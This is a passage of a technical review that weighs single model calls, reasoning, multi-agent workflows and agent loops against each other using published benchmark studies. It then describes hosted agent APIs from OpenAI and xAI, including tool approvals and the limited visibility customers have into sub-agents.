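| ARC-Challenge, Interactive Debate | 86.9 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.6 |

In Plan-and-Execute, one instance writes a plan and another follows it. In Interactive Debate, an aggregator takes the most common final answer from the debate.

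All three workflows raised the score with thinking off, but with thinking on they helped less, and two of them lowered it. A single call with thinking on also matched or beat the workflow with thinking off, except on ARC-Challenge, where it scored 0.3 points lower. We would expect this if the model now does some of the workflow's steps within its trace.

The evidence is thin, though. Reflection's loss on HumanEval is seven problems out of 164, and a model that already solves 96% has little room to improve. Li and colleagues report only one workflow per benchmark with thinking on. Their cost analysis covers only the runs with thinking off, so it can't show whether the search also became cheaper.

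### A whole workflow in one conversation

Many multi-agent workflows use the same base model for every role and change only the instructions and tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one model can reproduce such a workflow by playing each role in turn within a single conversation. The two versions produce transcripts with the same probabilities under three conditions:

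- A tool always has the same effect when it gets the same input.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool results.
- The model chooses tokens by a fixed rule, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction on the steps. Both versions start from the same task, so their histories match at the start. If the histories match before a step, both versions choose the same role and give the same model the same instructions and history, so the next message has the same probabilities in both. The tool results match too, so the histories still match after the step.

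This assumes that every agent in the original workflow sees the whole history. In practice, a program often passes each agent only part of it, so the single conversation contains more and scores differ somewhat. Xu and colleagues ran two kinds of automatically designed workflow with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks. Moving to one conversation changed scores by less than a point for their own method, OneFlow. For an earlier method, AFlow, the changes ranged from a 1.0-point gain to a 3.7-point loss.

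One conversation can also be cheaper because the model can reuse its earlier computation. If L is the length of the text visible at a step, ΔL the newly added part and G the text the model writes, then the costs are proportional to

separate agents: Σ(L + G)

one conversation: Σ(ΔL + G).

If three roles take 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens of input in turn, separate agents process 18,000 tokens in total, while a single conversation processes only 7,000. Xu and colleagues estimated that the saving for AFlow ranged from nothing on HumanEval to 63% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. They assumed that rereading earlier tokens is free, but providers charge a reduced price for it.

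They measured real running times with an open model, Qwen-3 8B, and found little difference. AFlow's average time per problem fell from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, while OneFlow's rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds. The saving doesn't require a single agent either, since separate calls to the same model could reuse computation if their prompts began with the same text.

A workflow that mixes base models can't share computation in this way, and a single model can't be expected to reproduce it. Mixing models can still be useful, but in a small test with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mixed workflow beat the best same-model version by at most 0.4 points on any benchmark.

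The result makes the number of agents a poor basis for deciding whether a system is agentic, and the number of calls is hardly better. Xu and colleagues' single agent still makes a separate call for each turn. But if the roles come in a fixed order and use no tools, a developer could put all their instructions into one prompt, and a reasoning model could write the plan, solution and critique in one trace. One call would then produce much the same text as six, with no change in what the system can affect. The proof doesn't cover merging the calls, though, and a model may follow six instructions less well when it gets them all at once.

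### Where several agents win

The best evidence for using several agents comes from tasks with tools. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Their "single agent" is a loop that repeatedly acts and sees the result, so they compare one loop with several. Tran and Kiela's single agent is one closed call, so the two studies can't be pooled as evidence about "single agents".

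In the four multi-agent designs, the agents worked independently, took direction from an orchestrator, exchanged messages as equals, or did both of the last two. The table shows each design's change relative to the single agent's score, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | One agent's score | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analyst tasks) | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
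| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

The gain on financial analysis is large, from 0.349 to 0.631 with an orchestrator. These tasks are easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news, another the company's regulatory filings, and a third can study its operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and may cover too little.

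PlanCraft tasks don't divide well. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. When an orchestrator split this among three agents, one looked up the recipe and another checked an inventory all three could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

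Extra computation may explain part of the finance gain. Kim and colleagues describe the token budgets as matched in one passage, but they equalised the maximum number of iterations. Elsewhere they report that the multi-agent designs needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. But extra computation can't explain the losses on PlanCraft, and those losses are good evidence that dividing a sequential task hurts performance.

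They also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. Extra agents helped little on web research and command-line tasks, even though single agents scored well below 45% there, and one design still gained 6% on office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%. The estimate also depends on a coefficient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

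Kim and colleagues come close to defining the measured gap itself. They call a task agentic if

(best interactive score − best single-pass score) / best interactive score > δ,

where δ is a threshold that depends on the task. This is the measured gap as a fraction of the loop's score, though without a stated budget. They add that a task can stop being agentic, and that software repair may become solvable in a single pass as models improve. But they chose benchmarks on which single-pass answers do badly and didn't run closed calls alongside the loops, so their scores can't show how large the gap is now.

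## What more thinking cannot replace: information from outside

An agent loop lets a model try possibilities and also brings in facts that were not in the prompt. The game of 24 requires only trying possibilities, which a reasoning model can do in its trace. Debugging the billing script may also require outside facts. Suppose the script crashes because one old refund in the shop's database has no currency code. The model can't find that record by reasoning about the script, so a person or a program has to look in the database.

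The inequality that Tran and Kiela used against multi-agent systems also applies to reasoning traces. A model writes its trace from the prompt and what it learned in training, so the trace can't contain information about the database that was in neither. The model may still guess well, since missing fields are a common fault and its training data probably included many examples, but it can't find out whether the guess is right.

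Running code falls between the two jobs. A program's output follows from its code and input, so a model with both in its prompt has all the facts it needs. But it may not be able to work out the output reliably by writing out the steps, while a computer can do it in a moment.

### Thought or interaction on the same budget

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) compared ways to use extra tokens on tasks where an agent can't see most of the facts at the start. The tasks came from WebArena, which has test versions of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent ran on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. It saw one page at a time and chose an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling, for up to 30 steps. It solved about 24% of 62 tasks when it wrote some reasoning before each action, and 15% when it didn't.

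The researchers then added computation in three ways:

- **More interaction:** when the agent announced that it had finished, a prompt told it to reconsider, and it could carry on acting.
- **More thought:** before each action, a prompt told the model to wait and think again, from one to four times.
- **More samples:** the model proposed three, five or seven actions at each step, and the most common one won.

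Extra interaction raised the success rate to at least 28%. With extra thinking, it levelled off at about 26%, and voting helped least although it used the most compute. Shen and colleagues explain that each further step can give the agent new information, while longer thinking only reorganises what it already has. For example, an agent that thinks longer about one hotel won't learn that a better one is listed on the next page.

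One of the paper's examples fits this explanation poorly. The agent had found the right address in an address book and stopped, although the task was to change the address. When prompted to reconsider, it noticed the mistake and went on to the edit button. It already had the facts it needed, so part of the gain may come from the reminder itself. The gain was also small, about three of the 62 tasks, and with repeated reminders the agent eventually replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The experiment was not a strong test of thinking either, because telling Gemma 3 to wait is a poor substitute for the reinforcement learning that teaches a reasoning model to use a long trace.

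### Putting the whole environment into the prompt

If all the relevant facts are in the prompt from the start, a loop has nothing left to look up. Nobody can put the live web in a prompt, because it is too large and keeps changing, but a software repository is a fixed set of files. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) calls such an environment fully observable and cites an estimate that 98% of the repositories on GitHub would fit into a context window of 2 million tokens, the size that Gemini 1.5 Pro offered.

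They tested the idea on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. These projects are unusually large, and only 21% of the tasks fitted into the window at first. Removing comments, test files and files in other languages raised this to 85%. For repositories that were still too big, a separate model call ranked the files by relevance, using only the folder structure and the problem report, and the prompt included as many of the top-ranked files as would fit. This step kept the files that needed changing 98.8% of the time. In the main call, the model restated the relevant code, reasoned step by step and wrote a patch (a set of edits).

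| Model | Whole repository in the prompt | Agentless (fixed workflow) | CodeAct (agent loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |

The whole-repository prompt scored higher with both models. But with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 32% it beat came from Agentless, a fixed workflow. The agent loop, CodeAct, scored 18.8%, which probably understates what a loop could do with that model, because nobody had tuned CodeAct for it. Agentless itself scored only 11% until Jiang and colleagues adapted it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CodeAct reached 58%, the highest score in their comparison. Claude's context window was too small for whole repositories, so they had Gemini 1.5 Pro select six files and Claude write the fix. That combination solved 48.6%, about 9 points less than CodeAct with Claude alone.

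The whole-repository system also used more than one call. For each task, the model wrote eight patches. Software then ran tests on them, including tests a model had written to reproduce the bug, and a majority vote picked the winner. Even a prompt containing every file in the repository couldn't include these test results, because the patches had to be written before they could be run.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the models without this testing, on a random sample of 100 tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%. Apart from the separate ranking step, this setup is the closest to a closed call. Testing and voting seem to have added several points for the older model and little or nothing for the newer one, though the sample may have been easier or harder than the full set. The older model's score fell from 32% to 9% when the prompt no longer asked for step-by-step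 reasoning, so it needed to search through the facts in writing as well as have them in the prompt.

This narrowed the measured gap but didn't make the work cheaper. The whole-repository method cost an average of $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Jiang and colleagues don't give separate costs for each model, but if these averages hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each solved task cost about $5.12 with the whole repository in the prompt and $1.88 with CodeAct. They estimate that caching could lower the whole-repository cost to about $0.73 per task, or $1.43 per solved task. That would require many questions about the same version of a repository, and the benchmark's tasks mostly use different versions.

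### A 64,000-token prompt against a loop

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, got nearly the opposite result on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 31% of them in a simple agent loop with access to a command line. The researchers then gave it a single 64,000-token prompt containing every file that the correct fix changes, along with other code from the repository, and it solved none of the tasks. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, solved 7% from the same kind of prompt. Only GPT-5-nano was tested both ways, so the comparison between the agent loop and the single prompt is based on one small model.

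Conversations in the loop generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, less than half the length of the single prompt. Raju and colleagues conclude that the loop succeeds by breaking the task into steps that each need little text. Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that long prompts reduce accuracy. Given a million tokens of code, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of tasks when the relevant files came first and 26% when they came last.

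A score of zero still needs another explanation, because GPT-5-nano could evidently write some of these fixes. Many of its patches were malformed, with wrong line numbers in the header or changes to files that didn't exist. Software may reject a patch with a bad header even if the fix itself is right. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model quote the old code and write its replacement, which requires no line numbers. In a loop, a failed edit produces an error message and the model can try again. Some of the 31-point gap may therefore come from formatting mistakes that a better output format would prevent without a loop. Raju and colleagues don't report how many patches failed for this reason.

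Model size probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than GPT-5-nano. But it can't explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's own scores vary widely. It solved 51% of the tasks in Jiang and colleagues' study but only 22% on LongSWE-bench, a similar test with long prompts that Raju and colleagues cite. The tasks and prompts differed, but the gap suggests that closed-call scores depend heavily on how the prompt is prepared.

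SWE-bench Verified is also less trusted than it once was. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests lower the score of either design, but training on the problems may favour the closed call, because a model that has learned a fix can reproduce it without looking anything up. A fair measurement of today's gap would test current models on newer problems, using the same model in both designs.

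### Thinking and external tools varied separately

The four-cell test from the section on cost needs scores with and without reasoning, both in a single call and in a loop. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) reports all four scores for five versions of Qwen3, an open model. It tests them on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions often require several web searches and a calculation. In the loop, one model alternated between planning, searching the web, writing code and keeping notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and each gap is the score with tools minus the score without them.

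| Model | No thinking, no tools | Thinking, no tools | No thinking, tools | Thinking, tools | Gap without thinking | Gap with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| 4B-Instruct | 9.7 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 8B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 16.4 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 7.3 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 32B | 9.7 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 10.3 |

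Turning thinking on narrowed the average gap between scores with and without the loop only slightly, from 8.8 points to 7.4. The gap shrank for three models but grew for two, which is not what we would expect if thinking could replace the loop. Without tools, thinking never added more than 3 points, or five questions. A 4-billion-parameter model with tools, using thinking only in the planner, scored 18.2%, compared with 12.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model without tools.

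This differs from Li and colleagues' results on programming and arithmetic, where switching on thinking removed much of the benefit of an outer workflow. The tasks explain the difference well, because a programming exercise contains everything the model needs, while a GAIA question usually depends on a web page. Searches made up about 70–90% of the tool calls in the GAIA tests, so the loop mostly fetched facts. But it also ran code and kept notes, and the researchers didn't equalise token budgets, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to new information.

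Thinking can lead a model to skip useful tool calls, as two questions show. One asks who was prime minister in April 1977 of the first place named in the Book of Esther. Without thinking, the 32B model searched for the place, which is India, then for its prime minister, and answered correctly. With thinking, it made only the first search and named the prime minister of Iran. On the other question, the same model calculated how many phone towers a road needed in its reasoning trace instead of using the coding tool, and answered zero when the correct answer was three.

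Thinking could also lead to too much searching. On a question about a museum photograph, the 32B model found the answer in three searches with thinking off. With thinking on, it used all 15 permitted calls without giving an answer. But thinking helped the model keep track of instructions. When asked for a time in thousands of hours, it answered 17 with thinking on and 17,000 with thinking off.

These models are small and score low, and one question is worth 0.6 points, so the differences between neighbouring cells mean little. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds using much stronger models with reasoning off. On the middle difficulty level, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, or 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also used a different web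 tool from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Still, a different scaffold might erase or double the gaps in the Qwen3 table.

### More reasoning inside a loop

Reasoning can also make a loop better at using the facts it gathers. *Compositional Investigation*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, tested this on five faults in software made of many small services. An agent had to collect evidence, connect events across services, find the faulty code and edit it. A program then tried to reproduce the fault to check the repair.

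All three reasoning models repaired all five faults, while each of the three models without reasoning repaired one. The cleanest comparison used a single base model, grok-4-1-fast, which repaired five with reasoning on and one with it off. Most failures were runs that never finished. According to Dhatri C and Yashwanth, reasoning helps the agent settle on an intermediate conclusion and move on to the next stage. Five faults are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but a change from one to five within one base model is hard to attribute to luck alone.

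If the loop gained this much, the measured gap between it and closed calls would widen unless closed calls gained as much. To do that, a closed call would have had to diagnose these faults without seeing the evidence.

More reasoning also helped in Mehta (2026), *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. Mehta had coding agents build a shared web page where a team posts and sorts notes. They built it 90 times from the same detailed specification, and a person checked each result against 14 requirements. The main comparison tested Claude Opus 4.7 at two reasoning settings, High and the more thorough xHigh, with and without a tool that let the agent operate the finished page in a browser.

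Only 5 of 18 runs met every requirement at the first attempt at High, compared with 16 of 18 at xHigh. Correction requests fell from 16 to 3, while the median cost rose by 9–29%, depending on the set-up. The browser tool raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh without improving the functional score. Most of that added cost came from rereading a history lengthened by screenshots and tool results.

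In Mehta's comparison, more thinking helped more than a browser did, but the agent could already get information from outside by executing code in every run, so the comparison was only with one additional tool. The browser also couldn't show the faults behind 55 of the 100 first-attempt failures across all 90 runs, which came from installing the application or packaging it to run on another machine. Mehta suggests that a tool that built and started the package might have caught them.

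The agents' environment sometimes differed from the Windows machine that Mehta used for grading, so an application could work for the agent and fail afterwards. The agent then had to anticipate a fault it couldn't observe. One common cause was a database module that doesn't compile in a minimal container. More careful reasoning can replace a lookup when the model has already learned the relevant fact, as it may have in this case during training.

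The result may not generalise far. Mehta used one application and one grader, didn't assign the settings at random, and could test xHigh on only one model. With a short added instruction to make the page look polished, only one run in six succeeded at the first attempt at either setting. It's also unclear what the higher setting did. In the plain set-up, the median run produced about 45,000 tokens at xHigh and 46,000 at High, so the gain there didn't come from longer traces.

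### Puzzles that running code makes easy

A dispute in 2025 over the limits of reasoning models turned largely on whether they could run code. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, gave several models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least

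2^n − 1 moves,

or 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to write out every move and couldn't run any code.

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have limits in exact computation and may face a basic barrier to general reasoning.

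In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also noted that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions, had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well with 15 disks and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full list would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but they show how a closed call can handle a task whose full answer is too long to write, by producing a program that a person can run.

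In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Hanoi puzzles and the disputed River Crossing puzzles, and replied that output limits couldn't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, well before reaching the output limit. The models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

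Small slips that add up over a long list could explain some of this. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing m moves without an error is

p^m.

A first error around move 40 suggests that the model has about a 97.5% chance of getting each move right. At that rate, it would have a 0.16% chance of completing 255 moves without an error, but only a 46% chance of completing the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles, so the error rate per move must rise with the size of the puzzle, and a constant error rate doesn't explain the collapse.

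Shojaee and colleagues deliberately barred the models from using tools. They compare the test to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand to show they understand the method. The restriction is fair for testing what a closed call can do, and the results are good evidence that the closed calls of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures. They don't show what the same models could do with a computer to carry out the procedure.

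Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on River Crossing puzzles with and without Python. Restricted to text, it failed on every nontrivial puzzle and sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were impossible. When it could run Python, it solved them, including one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Python tracked every position exactly, which the model had failed to do in writing, but added no facts about the puzzle.

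Running code wasn't enough by itself. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also solved the puzzles with up to five pairs when it could use Python. With 20 pairs, trying every sequence would have taken too long, so it ran a plausible shortcut and presented an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was wrong too, but it simulated the plan, and when the simulation failed, it switched to another method, which worked. Khan and colleagues describe individual conversations and give no success rates, so it's unclear how often a reasoning model would recover this way.

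## External tools and sub-agents behind a single request

Providers can now run code like o4-mini's puzzle programs behind an ordinary request, along with web searches and even further model instances.

### One request through OpenAI's Responses API

Suppose the shop sends the billing script, the failing test and the error message through the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for developers, with the hosted shell turned on. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe what happens next:

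1. OpenAI's software assembles the model's context from the prompt, any earlier conversation and the instructions for the tools.
2. The model reasons and proposes a command, such as one that runs the failing test.
3. The software runs the command in a container and adds the output to the context.
4. The model reads the output and proposes another command, perhaps an edit to the script, and the software runs that too.
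5. Once the model writes an answer without proposing another command, the software returns the reply.

This is the same kind of loop that Bolin describes for Codex, except that OpenAI runs it.

The model can propose several commands at once, which OpenAI's software runs in parallel sessions. The model can also cap the output of each command, for example at 1,000 characters. The software then keeps the beginning and end of the output and marks what it left out, so a useful line in the middle of a long test log may not reach the model.

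### Tools that read and tools that change things

The customer decides which tools to turn on, and they differ in what they can affect.

| Tool | What it can do | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Read public web pages | Whether to turn it on |
| File search | Read files the customer has uploaded | Which files to upload |
| Code interpreter | Run Python and change files in a container | Which files to supply |
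| Hosted shell | Run many kinds of program, change files in a container and contact permitted websites | Which websites to permit |
| Remote MCP server | Whatever the server offers, including actions | Which tools to allow and whether to approve each use |
| Computer use | Propose clicks and typing | The software that carries them out |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. A remote MCP server may be limited to searching documentation, or it may also take actions. In one OpenAI example, the request is to add a skincare product to a shopping cart.

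By default, OpenAI requests approval before it shares data with a remote server. The reply then contains the tool's name and the data the model would send, and the customer answers in a new request. Each approval covers one use of the tool. A customer who trusts the server can turn approvals off for some or all of its tools.

The approval setting also changes the number of requests. If the model uses a remote tool three times in a row, the customer sends four requests with approvals on and one with approvals off. The unsupervised version would therefore seem simpler if systems were judged by their number of requests.

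Customers can also limit which of a server's tools the model may use. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* suggests leaving out tools that can write data or have financial or security implications. Read-only tools carry risks too, because a malicious server can steal anything that enters the model's context. They may also have permission to do more than read. For example, the Gmail tools that OpenAI offers for its older models can only search and read messages, but they need an access token with the "gmail.modify" permission.

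### What OpenAI added in 2026

Before March 2026, the main way to run code inside a request was the code interpreter, which handles only Python. The new shell can also run Go or Java programs, start a web server and send requests to outside services. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 and later models to use it. Developers previously had to build and maintain such an environment themselves.

The shell works in a hosted workspace with its own files and databases. Xu and colleagues recommend putting large inputs there and letting the model open what it needs. They call packing everything into the prompt an "anti-pattern" because long prompts are expensive and hard for the model to navigate, but they give no measurements. Jiang and colleagues found that putting a whole repository in the prompt cost more than using an agent loop, but was also more accurate with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

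Outbound traffic from the workspace passes through a proxy, software that checks each destination against the customer's rules. Passwords stay outside the workspace, and the model receives only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password when a request goes to an approved site. This makes it harder for the model to leak a password, though the model can still use the account.

OpenAI also added compaction, which Codex relies on to shorten long histories. The model produces an encrypted summary of the earlier work, and the next context window contains that summary and the most valuable parts of the previous window. A single request can therefore run for longer than one context window allows. The encryption prevents the customer from reading what the model kept.

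In September 2026, OpenAI introduced the Agents API, which it advertises as a way to build an agent with "a single API call". A "single call" can now mean starting an entire agent. The call specifies a task, a model, tools and an environment, and the sample code also allows three sub-agents to run at once.

A customer can recover much of what happened inside a Responses API request. The reply is a list of items that can include tool calls and the final message. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the customer can also request the sources behind a web search and the output of any Python code. OpenAI returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form, but offers summaries. When sub-agents take part, OpenAI labels each item with the name of the agent that produced it, such as "/root/reviewer/tester". But the first code sample in its multi-agent guide keeps only the root agent's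 final answer, so a developer who copies it will see an ordinary reply.

### xAI's multi-agent model

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows its customers much less. xAI's *Multi Agent* guide describes a version of Grok 4.20 that launches several agents for every request. They discuss the question, and a leader combines their work into one answer.

The customer can choose 4 or 16 agents. In xAI's own software library, the setting for this is "agent_count". Customers who use OpenAI's library to call xAI's model set "reasoning effort" instead, where low and medium start 4 agents and high and extra-high start 16. On OpenAI's models, the same setting controls how much a model reasons. A developer who moves a program from OpenAI to xAI and leaves the effort on high, intending only to get more reasoning, could therefore start 16 agents instead of 4.

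The name can also mislead a researcher who plots accuracy against reasoning effort. With this model, going from medium to high quadruples the number of agents, so a rise in accuracy at that step could come from the extra agents and wouldn't show that a longer reasoning trace helps.

xAI bills the customer for the input, output and reasoning tokens of every agent, and for every tool call that any of them makes. It shows only the leader's tool calls and final response. On request, it will include the other agents' work in encrypted form, which lets the customer carry that work into a later turn without reading it.

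Cloudflare, which resells access to the model, published several sample responses in *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*. One responds to the prompt "What are the three laws of thermodynamics?" Another responds to a request for a summary of the week's news about xAI, with web search turned on. Both requests ran at medium effort, so each started 4 agents.

| | Thermodynamics | News about xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 11,014 | 98,165 |
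| Cached part of the input | 8,448 | 43,072 |
| Output tokens | 3,159 | 8,087 |
| Reasoning part of the output | 2,704 | 7,740 |
| Tool calls listed in the reply | 0 | 5 |
| Tool calls billed | 0 | 21 |
| Cost | $0.0128 | $0.2027 |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta* gives the prices per million tokens as $1.25 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $2.50 for output. With the formula from the section on cost, the thermodynamics answer comes to

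| Part | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,566 | $0.0032075 |
| Cached input | 8,448 | $0.0016896 |
| Output, including reasoning | 3,159 | $0.0078975 |
| Total | 14,173 | $0.0127946 |

The sample also includes the amount billed, 127,946,000 "ticks". xAI's *Cost Tracking* defines a dollar as 10 billion ticks, so the calculation matches the bill exactly. xAI therefore added no separate charge for running several agents.

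The visible answer accounts for 455 of the output tokens, which cost about a tenth of a cent, or 9% of the total. Those 455 tokens roughly match the length of the printed text, so xAI probably counts everything the other agents wrote as reasoning.

The question is only seven words long, so hidden instructions probably make up part of the input. But two of Cloudflare's other samples, also short requests at medium effort without tools, used 3,682 and 16,886 input tokens. Fixed instructions would have added about the same amount each time, so much of the variation probably comes from agents rereading their own and one another's messages.

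The tokens for the news request cost about $0.0977 at xAI's listed prices. The remaining $0.105 of the bill comes to exactly half a cent for each of the 21 tool calls. The reply lists only five of these calls: four searches and one visit to a web page. The sub-agents presumably made the other 16, and xAI charged the customer for them without showing what they searched for.

The model doesn't accept functions that run on the customer's own computers, so the customer can't use one to inspect or block a step. It does accept remote MCP servers, some of which can change things in outside services. If a sub-agent used one of these servers, the reply wouldn't list it.

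### OpenAI's ultra and pro modes

OpenAI also has modes that use more computation on one request, and it discloses less about them than about its developer feature for sub-agents. It says ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works the same way as that feature, but it doesn't say how many sub-agents an ultra request starts, so users can't tell how much search the setting adds.

Developers can also turn on a "pro" mode for GPT-5.6. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, this mode uses more tokens at the same price per token and is separate from reasoning effort. That description leaves unclear whether the extra tokens go into one longer trace or several parallel ones. If pro mode generates several answers and picks one, a fair comparison with an agent loop would let the loop make several attempts too.

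Two experiments could therefore use the same model at the same effort setting and still run different numbers of traces. Researchers could tell from the number of tokens billed that one experiment did more work, but not how the model organised that work.

### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can also change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean the model solved 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

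ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every provider the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations.

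| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results with each harness and come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the adapter scores 35.9 points higher and costs about a third less. ARC Prize also compared 167 pairs of runs in which the model solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

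OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation, based on earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest the same thing.

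On this explanation, the adapter made the search cheaper and more successful because the model no longer had to repeat earlier work. The "none" row complicates this, because the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning turned off, when the model should have had little or no hidden reasoning to keep. Much of that gain may come from how the adapter handles the visible history. ARC Prize changed the handling of hidden reasoning and visible history at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

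The 35.9-point difference is between two agent loops around the same model. With either harness, the model makes a move, sees the result and chooses again. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a closed call would do, or how it would compare with a loop.

The result still matters for measuring that gap, because OpenAI's hosted loop can keep the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while a simple loop written by a researcher may discard it. If the hosted version scores higher, the advantage may come from this retained reasoning, and a researcher could remove it by keeping the reasoning in both loops. The effect may be much smaller on other tasks. OpenAI reports an improvement of only 3% on SWE-bench when it ran reasoning models such as GPT-5 through the Responses API instead of its older interface, with the same prompt and set-up.

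News coverage of Astra shows how easily readers can miss a change of harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW's launch story made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

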